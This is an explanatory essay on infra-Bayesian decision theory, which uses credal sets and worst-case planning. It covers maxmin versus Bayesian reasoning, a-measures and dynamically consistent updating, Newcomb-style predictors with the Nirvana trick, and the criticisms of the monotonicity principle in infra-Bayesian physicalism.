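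Suppose an agent can guess each bit for the same payoffs as in Omega's game. With this credal set, it guesses 0 in the even positions and declines to guess in the odd ones, which guarantees an average of $0.55 per bit. A Bayesian who is equally certain about the even positions must still assign a probability to each odd bit, so it always finds a guess that looks profitable. If every odd bit turns out to be the opposite of its guess, the Bayesian averages $0.05 per bit. It cannot have given that sequence any weight in its prior, or it would have learned to predict it.

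Putting a prior over the credal set doesn't avoid this, because averaging its members produces another single distribution, with definite predictions about the odd bits. Kosoy explained the problem to Filan by saying that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

An infra-Bayesian agent can consider many such sets. One might concern the even bits, another the odd bits, and another the relation between each bit and the next. The agent has a prior over the sets, and values a policy by taking its lowest expected utility in each set and averaging these under the prior. The hope is that if the true environment lies in one of the sets, the agent will learn this and use it. As Kosoy and Pathak say, the approach therefore still needs the agent's class of hypotheses to contain the correct one, but even the correct one specifies the environment only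 partly. This is a much weaker assumption than realizability, since "every other bit is a 0" can be true of a world that no agent could fully describe.

Learning theorists could already avoid assuming realizability by proving agnostic guarantees. An agnostic guarantee makes no assumption about the world and compares the learner with the best member of a fixed class, such as a class of strategies. Diffractor and Vanessa note that classical results of this kind exist for prediction, but few exist for reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, observes the result and collects rewards. The best result they found for Bayesian inference depends on ergodicity, which means roughly that the world settles into a stable statistical pattern. More recently, Kosoy and Pathak similarly write that agnostic reinforcement learning usually needs an impractical amount of data.

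### Why each field takes the minimum

Economists arrived at the maxmin rule mainly by thinking about people. Traeger (2022), in *Deliberate Choice under a Lack of Confidence*, says that the large literature on ambiguity focuses on describing behaviour. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, survey it as work on beliefs that no Bayesian prior can quantify. In both accounts, the set of probabilities represents something about the person choosing, such as her limited evidence or her dislike of unknown odds.

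Kosoy and Appel wanted lower bounds on performance. The basic bound is that if the true environment is in the set, a policy's expected utility cannot be below its minimum over the set. They call whatever picks the worst environment "Murphy", but the agent need not believe that the world is hostile. They point out that if the world isn't hostile, the agent will do better than its guarantee.

The Ellsberg experiments therefore have little bearing on the case for infra-Bayesianism. That case would be the same if most people had been indifferent between betting on red and betting on black. Wald's work in statistics is the closer precedent.

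Proving a guarantee doesn't show that an agent should maximize it, however. Someone could accept the lower bounds as theorems and still choose a policy with a slightly lower minimum that does far better in most of the environments she considers possible. The same group of researchers had earlier disagreed about this choice.

### Soares's rejection of the maxmin rule

In 2014 Nate Soares, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a series of posts about a conversation with an advocate of maxmin, whom he called Sir Percy. Percy is offered bets on a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. One ticket pays $1.10 on heads, another pays $1.10 on tails, and each costs 50 cents. He refuses either ticket on its own because its worst expected result is a loss of 6 cents, but he would buy both together because he would gain 10 cents for certain.

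Soares (2014), in *Knightian uncertainty*, argued that this rule doesn't deliver the caution it promises. His main example has two boxes with two drawers each. The player faces one of the boxes, does not know which, and picks a drawer. Drawer A has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of winning $99,300 in Box 1 or $99,500 in Box 2. Drawer B pays a sure amount. The expected results are:

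| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer A | $3 | $5 | $3 |
| Drawer B | $2 | $10 | $2 |

A maxmin player who has no probabilities for the boxes and treats dollars as utility would take drawer A, which loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. A Bayesian would take drawer A only if she were more than 5/6 sure of facing Box 1.

An expected utility maximizer who treated dollars as utility and knew that she faced Box 1 would also choose drawer A, so the frequent loss is not really due to maxmin. The example does show that a maxmin agent is cautious about one kind of uncertainty and neutral about the other. Soares thought caution belonged in the utilities. He would turn down a gamble that gains him $1 with probability 0.999 and otherwise loses him $998, because losing $998 hurts more than the extra dollars help. If the same numbers were utilities, he would accept, since they would already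 account for how much the loss hurts.

Soares also denied that the rule expresses humility. Suppose a tennis match is already over and one player was far better, but you don't know which. If you say that your probability for a given player's victory should be either 0 or 1, then under maxmin you would refuse a bet on either player, even at a billion to one in your favour. Soares preferred to assign a probability and act on it while expecting to revise it. His most fundamental objection was that maxmin treats a person's own ignorance as a feature of the world, as though nature would settle every ambiguous question against her. He wrote that a Bayesian also becomes defensive when there is evidence of an adversary, but can stop when the evidence changes.

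Some readers defended parts of Percy's behaviour. One pointed out that if I toss a coin, look at it and hide it from you, you should give heads a probability of 1/2 but shouldn't offer to take either side of a bet, because I would choose the winning side. Another reader objected that Percy would avoid free information. If a fair coin decides which of his two tickets he must buy, he accepts the deal before the toss but refuses either ticket after it, so he would rather not see the result. A third reader blamed updating rather than maxmin, and said that an agent which chose its whole policy in advance might avoid the problem. Infra-Bayesianism later took much the same position.

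One commenter came even closer to the later theory, proposing that an agent's ordinary uncertainty comes from its prior over computable worlds, and its Knightian uncertainty from its inability to compute the resulting expectations. The agent would then make worst-case assumptions about what it could not compute. The commenter doubted that this explained most ambiguity aversion in people, which might still be a bias.

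Soares rejected maxmin as a rule for idealized agents, but allowed that overconfident humans might find it a useful heuristic. The problem of realizability hardly arises for an idealized agent, because it can consider every hypothesis. Soares expected limited agents to set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of". But that phrase assigns no probabilities to observations, so an agent can't calculate with it until it guesses what the unknown possibilities would imply. A credal set lets the agent leave those probabilities unspecified.

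Soares's charge that maxmin agents must play defensively forever applies to an agent with one fixed set of probabilities. It applies less clearly to an agent with a prior over many sets, which can learn that Omega picks its questions at random and start to bet. The drawers are a more lasting problem, because an infra-Bayesian agent whose only hypothesis leaves the choice of box open takes drawer A, and the theory gives no reason to regard that as a mistake.

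### What was borrowed and what was rediscovered

Kosoy's first version, called incomplete models, dealt only with predicting sequences, but each hypothesis was already a closed, convex set of distributions. Appel planned to combine Kosoy's scattered posts into one write-up, but the details did not work, and Kosoy then found a more general structure that included the earlier ideas as special cases. By their own account, Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel wrote the text and filled out the proofs.

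The work on infra-Bayesianism credited imprecise probability, the general theory of credal sets, as its foundation. Kosoy told Filan that she had not read much about it when she had the idea, and had probably only vaguely heard of it. The use of sets was therefore partly a rediscovery. She said the main novelty was the connection with reinforcement learning.

Diffractor and Vanessa wanted the agent to remain dynamically consistent, and they reported that they "could find no good update rule for a set of environments" that met this requirement. They solved the problem by attaching extra numbers to each distribution. Economists had met the same problem decades earlier, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 rule had also added something to the set, the reference act.

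Kosoy later acknowledged the precedent. When someone wrote that researchers in imprecise probability had never found a good update rule, she replied that the correct one was in Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 paper. They treated beliefs as rankings of actions, but their result was equivalent. She wrote that the new contribution was mainly the link between imprecise probability and reinforcement learning theory, and its consequences for problems such as those involving predictors. She doubted that the update rule had been necessary for good guarantees, and thought that good learning algorithms, which she had then only begun to work on, mattered more in practice.

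By October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak had credited Isaac Levi with the term "credal set" and Peter Walley with a general theory of imprecise probability, in a paper on how efficiently infra-Bayesian agents can learn. They also write that natural axioms on preferences imply the maxmin rule, a theorem Gilboa and Schmeidler proved in 1989.

The theorem gives the rule less support than this suggests. It derives a set of priors from preferences that already satisfy uncertainty aversion, whereas the designer of an infra-Bayesian agent starts with a set and has to decide how the agent should use it. The later argument by Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues fits that situation better, but it relies on their Caution axiom, which Soares would have had no reason to accept.

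## Beliefs and updating in infra-Bayesianism

An infra-Bayesian agent keeps to its plan because its beliefs include, for each distribution in the set, an extra number that records the utility it would have received if things had turned out differently. These numbers let the agent keep judging the whole plan by its worst case after an observation has ruled out part of it.

### What a set of distributions leaves out

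Suppose a set contains two distributions, one that gave an observation a probability of 0.5 and another that gave it 0.01. Prior-by-prior updating ignores this difference, as Kovach objected. An agent can keep the information by deleting the histories that the observation ruled out, without rescaling the probabilities of the rest to total 1. Each distribution then becomes a measure, which is like a probability distribution except that its total need not be 1. Here the totals are 0.5 and 0.01.

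Diffractor and Vanessa use another example to show that the totals are not enough. An agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "heads" or "tails". Its reward depends on which of two environments it is in, and it has no probabilities for them.

| Environment | If the coin shows heads | If the coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| COPY | "heads" earns 1, "tails" earns 0 | "tails" earns 1, "heads" earns 0 |
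| REVERSE HEADS | "tails" earns 1, "heads" earns 0 | 0.5 whatever the agent says |

When the coin shows tails, saying "tails" helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. That leaves two sensible plans:

| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The agent plans to say "tails" every time, and then the coin shows heads. Heads had a probability of 1/2 in both environments, so both measures now total 0.5 and the totals don't help the agent tell the environments apart. Each answer now earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. An agent that only looks ahead is therefore indifferent between the answers, although it clearly preferred "tails" at the start.

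The preference came from the tails half of the plan, which no longer applies once the coin shows heads. If the coin had shown tails, the agent would have said "tails" and earned 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. Multiplied by the probability of tails, these add 0.5 and 0.25 to the plan's value. If the agent still counts these amounts after seeing heads, saying "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, which guarantees 0.25. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75, which guarantees 0.5, so the agent says "tails", as it planned.

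If the agent had mistakenly planned to say "heads" after tails, the numbers to add back would be 0 and 0.25. Saying "heads" would then guarantee 0.25, and saying "tails" would guarantee 0. The better answer after heads therefore depends on what the agent would have said after tails.

These figures are for an agent that doesn't randomize. An agent with a private source of randomness could guarantee 0.625 by saying "heads" a quarter of the time after seeing heads. Diffractor and Vanessa exclude such policies because an agent shouldn't assume it has random bits that the rest of the world can neither read nor influence. In their framework, an agent randomizes by feeding a number into a generator that belongs to the environment and may be biased or insecure. A maxmin agent can therefore hedge by randomizing only if its hypotheses imply that the generator is sound.

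### A-measures and infradistributions

An a-measure, short for affine measure, is a pair (λμ, *b*). Here μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor, and *b* is a constant. Neither λ nor *b* can be negative. The a-measure gives an option *f* the value

λ × (expected utility of *f* under μ) + *b*.

After the coin shows heads in the example, both a-measures have λ = 0.5. The constant is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS.

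The scale factor and the constant together let the agent favour the distribution under which an observation was more likely. Suppose the two distributions gave the observation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, and the agent would have earned 0.6 under either one if the observation had not occurred. The constants are then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594. The agent now chooses between an option that earns 1 under the first distribution and 0 under the second, and an option that earns the reverse. The first option is worth 0.8 under the first distribution and 0.594 under the second, while the second option is worth 0.3 and 0.604. The agent picks the first option because its worst case is 0.594, compared with 0.3 for the second. Under prior-by-prior updating, both options would have a worst case of 0.

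An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that values each option by its worst member:

*V*(*f*) = the minimum, over the a-measures in the set, of λ × (expected utility of *f* under μ) + *b*.

The set must be closed and convex, like a credal set. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and the set must be normalized so that a constant utility of 0 has value 0 and a constant utility of 1 has value 1. An ordinary credal set is the case where every λ is 1 and every *b* is 0.

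Different sets of a-measures can produce the same value for each option. Suppose a set contains an a-measure with 0.5 on each of two outcomes and a constant of 0. Adding one with 0.3 on the first outcome, 0.5 on the second and a constant of 0.2 doesn't change any option's value, because the new member is never worth less than the old one when utilities are between 0 and 1. The theory adds every member that leaves all the values unchanged, so that each way of valuing options has a single standard set. Some of these additions have negative amounts on some outcomes, with a constant large enough to make up for them. Diffractor and Vanessa compare these to negative probabilities in quantum mechanics, which appear in the intermediate steps of a calculation but not in its results.

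In practice an agent needs to store only the corners of the set, since the minimum always falls on one of them. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) do this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, which describes what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. For the three-colour urn, the corners are two distributions, one with no black balls and one with 60.

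Infradistributions are more general than the beliefs in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem. An infradistribution needn't satisfy certainty-independence, so halving every utility may not halve an option's value. It only has to assign a better option at least as high a value as a worse one, and a mixture of two options at least the average of their values. A single probability distribution is the special case in which a mixture's value always equals that average.

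Diffractor and Vanessa now describe their original notation as obsolete and recommend Brittany Gelb's sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead. The sequence uses only credal sets until its fifth part, *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, which replaces a-measures with contributions (measures whose total is at most 1). It counts losses instead of utilities, so the worst case is a maximum. Any shortfall from 1 adds no loss, so it counts as the best possible result. If loss is 1 minus utility, a contribution is an a-measure in which λ and *b* add up to 1.

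### Mixtures and unions of hypotheses

An agent can have ordinary or Knightian uncertainty between two infradistributions, each a set of a-measures. Aryal and colleagues represent ordinary uncertainty by a weighted mixture, which pairs each a-measure in one set with each in the other and averages every pair with the same fixed weights. They represent Knightian uncertainty by a union, which combines the members of both sets without weights.

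Suppose one hypothesis about the urn allows any number of black balls from 0 to 60, and another allows only 30. A bet on black is worth 0 under the first and 1/3 under the second. If the agent mixes the hypotheses with equal weights, the bet is worth 1/6, the average of the two values. If it takes their union, the bet is worth 0. In infra-Bayesianism, an imagined adversary called Murphy can choose freely within each hypothesis but can't change the weights between them.

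### The update rule

Suppose the agent observes an event *L*. Let *g* be what it would have earned in each history outside *L*, given its utility function and its plan. The agent then updates in three steps:

1. It restricts each measure to *L*, deleting the histories that the observation has ruled out and leaving the rest at their old size.
2. It adds to each constant the value that the deleted histories would have contributed. For an a-measure (λμ, *b*), this is λ times the expectation of *g* under μ, counting only histories outside *L*.
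3. It renormalizes the set. It subtracts from every constant the value that the set now gives to earning 0 from here on. It then divides every measure and constant by a single number, so that earning 1 from here on has a value of 1.

After the first two steps, an option *f* has the same value that the plan "*f* inside *L* and *g* outside it" had before the observation. So if two plans differ only inside *L*, the agent ranks them as it did then. The third step subtracts the same amount from both values and divides both by the same positive number. This doesn't change the ranking, so the update is dynamically consistent.

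Write *V*(*f*, *g*) for the original value of a plan that yields *f* inside *L* and *g* outside it. The three steps together give

new value of *f* = [*V*(*f*, *g*) − *V*(0, *g*)] / [*V*(1, *g*) − *V*(0, *g*)].

If the set contains a single probability distribution, *V* is the sum of a part from inside *L* and a part from outside it. The outside part, which comes from *g*, is the same in all four terms, so it cancels. The numerator is then the expectation of *f* counted only inside *L*, and the denominator is the probability of *L*. Their ratio is the conditional expectation from Bayes' rule. With several distributions, *g* may not cancel, because the minimum can fall on a different distribution in each term.

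Aryal and colleagues checked this special case in simulation. They gave a Bayesian agent and an infra-Bayesian agent the same hypotheses about two gambles with unknown odds, and put all of the infra-Bayesian agent's uncertainty into one a-measure. The two agents' results were identical in four different environments when run with the same random numbers. This confirms that the program matches the algebra, but it isn't evidence about which agent does better when they differ.

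The formula also shows why the rule is equivalent to Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 rule. Their agent ranks options by *V*(*f*, *g*), where *g* is the reference act. The infra-Bayesian formula only shifts and rescales those values, so the two rules always rank options in the same order.

The rescaling matters when the agent has a prior over several hypotheses. After the observation, each hypothesis's new weight is proportional to its old weight times its denominator, *V*(1, *g*) − *V*(0, *g*). For a single distribution, the denominator is the probability of *L*, as in Bayes' rule. For a larger set, it measures how much the agent still has at stake inside *L*, given what it would have earned outside.

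### The urn after "not yellow"

In the urn game, the agent plans to guess "red" or "black" and then hears that the ball is not yellow. Let yellow's payment be *y*. The distribution that gives black a probability of *p* becomes an a-measure with 1/3 on red, *p* on black and a constant of (2/3 − *p*) × *y*. Before renormalizing, the two guesses have these values:

| | "Red" | "Black" |
|---|---|---|
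| Yellow would have paid 1 | minimum of 1/3 + (2/3 − *p*) = 1/3 | *p* + (2/3 − *p*) = 2/3 |
| Yellow would have paid 0 | 1/3 | minimum of *p* = 0 |

These are the values that the maxmin rule gave to Ellsberg's four bets. The agent says "black" in the first case and "red" in the second, as it planned, and it would not pay the dealer to exchange one ticket for the other, so it is dynamically consistent. It violates consequentialism because it chooses differently after the same observation, even though the two cases differ only in a prize it can no longer win.

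Renormalizing leads to the same extreme beliefs as the economists' fixed reference acts. If yellow would have paid 1, the agent believes there are no yellow balls, and if yellow would have paid 0, it believes there are no black ones. An agent that used either belief for another purpose would make serious mistakes.

Payments on yellow between 0 and 1 show why the theory needs a-measures. If yellow would have paid 0.5, a bet on black with a prize of 1 is worth the minimum of *p* + (2/3 − *p*)/2, which is 1/3. If the prize falls to 0.5, the bet is worth *p*/2 + (2/3 − *p*)/2, which is also 1/3. No credal set can produce both values, because under the maxmin rule halving a prize halves the value of the bet. Hanany and Klibanoff weakened their consistency requirement because of the same obstacle, whereas infra-Bayesianism keeps the full requirement and allows a wider class of beliefs.

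The third step of the update can fail. Suppose yellow pays 0.4, but the agent has to claim the prize after hearing "yellow". Its best plan is to say "red" if the ball isn't yellow, which guarantees 1/3. After it hears "yellow", the a-measures have 2/3 − *p* on yellow and a constant of 1/3, so claiming the prize is worth the minimum of 0.4 × (2/3 − *p*) + 1/3, which is 1/3, at *p* = 2/3. Refusing the prize is also worth 1/3, so the agent is indifferent between claiming it and refusing it. The denominator in the formula is 0, as it is when a Bayesian conditions on an event with probability 0, even though the set gives yellow an upper probability of 2/3.

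A broader prior solves this. An agent that also gives some weight to the hypothesis that there are exactly 30 black balls takes the prize, because doing so is better under that hypothesis and no worse under the other. The other hypothesis, under which the choice makes no difference, drops to a weight of 0. The theory relies on the prior including some hypothesis under which the agent's choice still matters.

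### The coin with an ambiguous signal

In the coin example, the agent hears whether "heads" agrees with an event *E* of unknown probability *q*, and then either bets on heads or takes a sure 0.4. Suppose it hears "agree". The restricted measure has ½*q* on heads and ½(1 − *q*) on tails. The constant depends on what the agent would have done after "disagree":

| Plan for "disagree" | Constant | Value of betting now | Value of taking 0.4 now |
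|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | ½(1 − *q*) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Take 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

In the first row, betting is worth ½*q* + ½(1 − *q*), which is 0.5 for any *q*. The bets in the two branches hedge each other, and the constant preserves the hedge after the signal rules out one branch. An agent that planned to bet in both cases still bets, so the signal does not harm it.

An agent that planned to take the sure 0.4 in both cases also sticks to its plan. It values that plan at 0.4 and switching to the bet at only 0.2, because it would then be betting in one branch without the hedge in the other. Betting in both branches would have been worth 0.5. The update preserves the agent's plan, good or bad. An agent that tries to improve its plan one branch at a time can get stuck, so it has to choose the whole policy at the start.

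If the infra-Bayesian agent does so, I. J. Good's result about free information also holds for it, because it can rely on itself to follow a policy of ignoring the signal. When *q* is known only to be at least 0.5, a consistent planner would pay to avoid the signal, but the infra-Bayesian agent would pay nothing, since it can bet whatever the signal is.

However, choosing a whole policy is computationally demanding. If an agent hears ten yes-or-no signals in a row and makes a two-way choice after each, it must plan for 2,046 situations and has 2^2,046 possible policies. An expected utility maximizer avoids comparing them all by working backwards and choosing an action for each situation separately. A maxmin agent can do this safely only in special cases, such as when its set is rectangular. Aryal and colleagues' agent compares a finite list of candidate policies at each step, which is manageable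 because their problems end after one choice and then repeat.

### Beliefs that depend on prizes and plans

An infra-Bayesian agent's beliefs after an observation depend on the evidence, its utility function, and its plans for histories that did not occur. For example, suppose an agent gives equal weight to the two hypotheses about the urn, one allowing any number of black balls and the other exactly 30, and then learns that the drawn ball is not yellow. The weight of the first hypothesis falls from 1/2 to 1/3 if a yellow ball would have paid 0, but rises to 3/5 if it would have paid 1.

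This is because the first hypothesis gives "not yellow" a lower probability of 1/3 and an upper probability of 1, while the second gives it exactly 2/3. The update uses the lower probability when the missed prize was the worst possible and the upper probability when it was the best. Two agents with the same prior and the same evidence can therefore disagree about which hypothesis the evidence supports. Hanany and Klibanoff's rules also allow such agents to disagree. Nobody could use such an agent's probability for the first hypothesis in a different decision.

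The belief can also lead the agent to choose badly if something happens that its plan didn't cover. In the coin example, after either answer, an agent that planned to bet in both branches values bets as if the coin had certainly landed heads. If somebody unexpectedly raises the sure amount from 0.4 to 0.9 after "agree", taking it is worth 0.45 in the worst case and betting is worth 0.5, so the agent turns down 0.9 for a bet on a fair coin. Had it foreseen the offer, it would have planned to take 0.9 after "agree" and 0.4 after "disagree", which guarantees 0.65. If it knew *q* was between 0.45 and 0.55, it would accept any sure amount above 0.55, so the mistake is much smaller when the set is narrow.

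One reader of the 2020 introduction changed the COPY and REVERSE HEADS example to illustrate the objection. In the changed version, saying "heads" after the coin shows heads earns 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS instead of 0. The best plan is still to say "tails" every time. But once the coin shows heads, saying "heads" earns at least 0.1, while saying "tails" might earn nothing. The reader asked why the agent should stick to its original plan instead of taking the better guarantee now. Another reader asked what feature of the world makes one set of a-measures correct, since the constants seemed to be a way to justify a choice, not a description of anything.

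The reply to the second reader was that a credal set represents the definite claim that the true distribution is in the set. A general infradistribution represents a graded claim, in which the guaranteed performance varies with the true distribution. This gives the set a meaning, but only in terms of how well the agent will do by its own utility function. It doesn't restore a belief about the urn that someone with different aims could share.

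Any maxmin agent that always keeps its plans has some version of this drawback. Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011), in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, accept it and give algorithms for such updating that they describe as easy to implement. In the theory that Gul and Pesendorfer (2018) present in *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, by contrast, the value of an option after an event depends only on what it yields within that event, and agents work backwards and never change their preferences. The drawback of this theory is that agents may care about when they learn something even if it makes no difference to what they receive.

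Defenders of updateless decision theory think that the dependence is correct. Under that theory, an agent chooses the policy that looks best before any observation and then follows it. Diffractor and Vanessa present infra-Bayesianism as a way to implement it. The standard argument for the theory is counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on heads. An agent that has already seen heads only loses $100 by paying, but judged before the toss, a policy of paying earns $4,950 on average and a policy of refusing earns nothing.

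*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* analyzes this case by assigning a loss of 1 to losing $100 and a loss of 0 to gaining $10,000. The expected loss is 0.5 for paying and about 0.99 for refusing, so the infra-Bayesian agent pays. According to the same post, causal and evidential decision theory, the two standard accounts of how choices relate to outcomes, both recommend refusing. An agent that expected to meet such predictors would want to be the kind that pays, and would buy a device to force itself to pay if it could.

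Counterfactual mugging only partly supports the infra-Bayesian update. In that example, what the agent receives on tails depends on what it would do on heads, but in the urn, yellow pays the same whether the agent would have said "red" or "black". Someone can therefore pay the mugger because her policy affects both branches and still think, without contradiction, that a missed prize is no reason to prefer black to red. Defending the urn choice requires the further claim that the agent should choose by the value of the whole policy, as judged at the start, even when the branches do not influence each other.

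The best argument for that stronger view is that someone designing a learning algorithm wants a guarantee about how the agent will perform. The designer states this guarantee from the standpoint of the prior, before any data arrive, and an agent that abandoned its policy halfway could fall short of it. In the discussion of the introduction, a defender of the theory added that Bayes' rule faces the same challenge, since one could ask why a Bayesian's present beliefs should follow from a prior that was itself subjective. The comparison is fair as far as consistency goes, but a Bayesian can be consistent without her update depending on her prizes.

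The same defender accepted that an agent sometimes has reason to trust its later judgment over its earlier one, for example after running computations whose results it could not have predicted. Another participant doubted that consistency was worth much to a limited agent that keeps discovering situations its model left out, because such an agent rarely returns to the position from which it made its plan. The offer of a sure 0.9 is a small example of this. An agent that can't list every offer it might receive will sometimes hold to a plan it would have rejected if it had thought of the offer in time.

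## What planning for the worst case does to an infra-Bayesian agent's choices

An infra-Bayesian agent plans against Murphy, an imagined adversary who sees the agent's whole policy before picking an environment. This makes it possible to model predictors, which respond to what an agent would do as well as to what it has done.

### Newcomb's problem and the Nirvana trick

The physicist William Newcomb devised a problem in which an agent faces a transparent box, worth 1, and an opaque box. The agent can take both boxes or take only the opaque one, which philosophers call one-boxing. A predictor has already put a prize worth 10 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and otherwise left the box empty.

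| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 11 | 1 |

Taking both boxes earns 1 more than taking one, whatever the predictor did, so causal decision theory recommends taking both. But if the predictor is reliable, agents that take one box leave with 10 and agents that take both leave with 1.

An agent that uses simple worst-case reasoning also takes both boxes. Suppose its set contains one environment with a full box and one with an empty box. Murphy picks the empty box whatever the agent does, so one-boxing is worth 0 and taking both is worth 1. The set leaves out the connection between the agent's policy and the contents of the box. The agent can't restore that connection by simulating the predictor, because the predictor is already simulating the agent, as Kosoy told Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism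 with Vanessa Kosoy*.

The Nirvana trick supplies the connection. The designer writes one environment for each policy the predictor might expect, and each environment fills the box according to its own fixed prediction. If the agent ever acts against that prediction, it receives the highest possible reward, called Nirvana. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, and therefore avoids any environment that predicts wrongly. If the highest reward is 11, the values are:

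| | Environment predicts one-boxing | Environment predicts two-boxing | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | 11 (Nirvana) | 10 |
| Take both boxes | 11 (Nirvana) | 1 | 1 |

The agent takes one box. It never expects to reach Nirvana, which is there only to make Murphy choose the environment that predicts correctly.

Appel at first thought the trick was a strange hack that happened to work, but later found that it followed from a more elegant version of the mathematics. That version uses contributions, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1, so a hypothesis can delete the histories in which the predictor is wrong. The missing probability already counts as the best possible result, so the designer doesn't need to add a special reward.

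Choosing the size of the reward is harder. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. Murphy can choose the environment in which the predictor expects the agent to take both. The large box is then empty, so the agent can never prove the prediction wrong and is guaranteed only 1.

Now suppose the predictor errs 1% of the time and fills the box anyway. An agent that would take only the full box now has a 1% chance of reaching Nirvana in that environment. If Nirvana is worth 11, the environment is worth 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1, and Murphy still chooses it. An infinite reward would deter Murphy, because even a 1% chance of it has infinite expected value.

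But an infinite reward fails for agents that randomize. An agent that randomizes between one box and two will contradict any fixed prediction some of the time, so every randomized policy looks infinitely good. A finite reward reduces this error but does not remove it. In the original problem, one-boxing with probability 10/11 appears to guarantee about 10.09, which is better than one-boxing for certain. Against a predictor that predicted one-boxing with the same probability, it would earn only 9.18. This is another reason for considering only deterministic policies, in addition to the fact that the theory does not assume an agent has private random bits.

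Aryal and colleagues ran Newcomb's problem with these payoffs and an imperfect predictor. If the predictor's accuracy is *a*, one-boxing earns 10*a* on average and taking both boxes earns 10(1 − *a*) + 1. The two are equal at *a* = 0.55, and the program correctly switched from taking both boxes to taking one at that accuracy.

But the experiment tests very little of the theory. The researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's formula, so it had nothing to learn and Murphy had nothing to choose. An expected utility maximizer using the same formula to evaluate policies would have switched at the same point. The agent also didn't need the Nirvana trick, since its beliefs could depend directly on the policy. This also allowed it to randomize, and the researchers report that it found the best policy in other games with predictors, some of which require randomizing.

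### An agent inside its own model

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, extended the theory to agents that are part of the physical world they model. Most models of learning separate the agent from its environment and describe the world through the agent's actions and observations. To illustrate the problem with this, Kosoy described to Filan an AI whose camera someone covers with a towel. "Every pixel is black" is a very simple event in terms of observations. The AI could seriously consider that a constant of physics changes whenever this happens, since that hypothesis is hardly more complicated than ordinary physics. A physicist would dismiss it, because a covered camera is a complicated event in terms of particles and fields and has no special importance.

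A physicalist hypothesis describes the physical universe and the outputs of computer programs together. The agent finds itself in that universe by looking for places where its own source code is running and the inputs the code receives there. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different if the program had given a different output. An operation called the bridge transform uses this test to turn a belief about physics and programs into a belief about which programs are running.

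The agent's values also concern programs. If it cares about a person, it cares whether the universe runs the computation that makes up that person's experience, but not how many copies run. Kosoy argues that nobody can say how many copies there are, because a computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors, or one with thicker wires, could count as running a program once or twice.

### The monotonicity principle

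In this framework, an agent can only act as if no event had negative value. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle, which requires that running more programs never make things worse by the agent's values. It follows in four steps from the bridge transform and the worst-case rule.

1. The agent can describe the universe at many levels, such as tennis balls, atoms or quantum fields, and a finer description may always exist.
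2. A finer description might reveal programs that the coarser one missed, so the agent can be certain that a program is running but never certain that it isn't.
3. If the agent dislikes a program, the worst case is that the program is already running somewhere.
4. Running it again changes nothing in that case, so avoiding it gains the agent nothing.

Suppose a program simulates a suffering person and is worth −5 if it runs anywhere. Somebody offers to run a pleasant program, worth 1, if the agent runs the unpleasant one. Since the agent likes the pleasant program, the worst case is that the pleasant program isn't running anywhere else.

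| | Suffering program already runs somewhere | It runs nowhere else | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Accept | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The agent accepts. It would accept for any positive gain, however terrible the suffering.

In the discussion of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy described other consequences of the principle. The destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome, and creating a separate world can never be bad overall. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, nothing is worse than death. It may prefer seeing a red room to seeing a green one, but it must like seeing both at least as much as seeing only one, and seeing either at least as much as seeing nothing. When a reader objected that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death, Kosoy replied that she didn't know how to model such people, and listed possible answers from "boring"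 to "weird". She told Filan that the principle was "the weirdest and most controversial, unclear thing about the whole framework".

In 2023, a critic argued that the problem extends beyond physicalism. The argument assumes that each additional identical copy of a bad experience adds less badness than the one before, and that an infra-Bayesian agent expects the worst of everything it has not observed, such as the inside of quarks. The agent then acts as though a vast number of copies of any torture already exist there. If badness grows with the square root of the number of copies, adding one copy to a trillion adds only half a millionth as much badness as the first copy did. A child's ice cream keeps its full value because the worst case contains no hidden ice creams, so the agent would torture someone for a century to get the child one.

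A Bayesian who believes the universe is huge may also think it contains many copies of everything. But she has no reason to expect more hidden tortures than hidden ice creams, so she isn't biased in this way. The critic noted that an agent could avoid the problem by counting every copy in full, but physicalism would then need reworking, since it depends on not counting copies.

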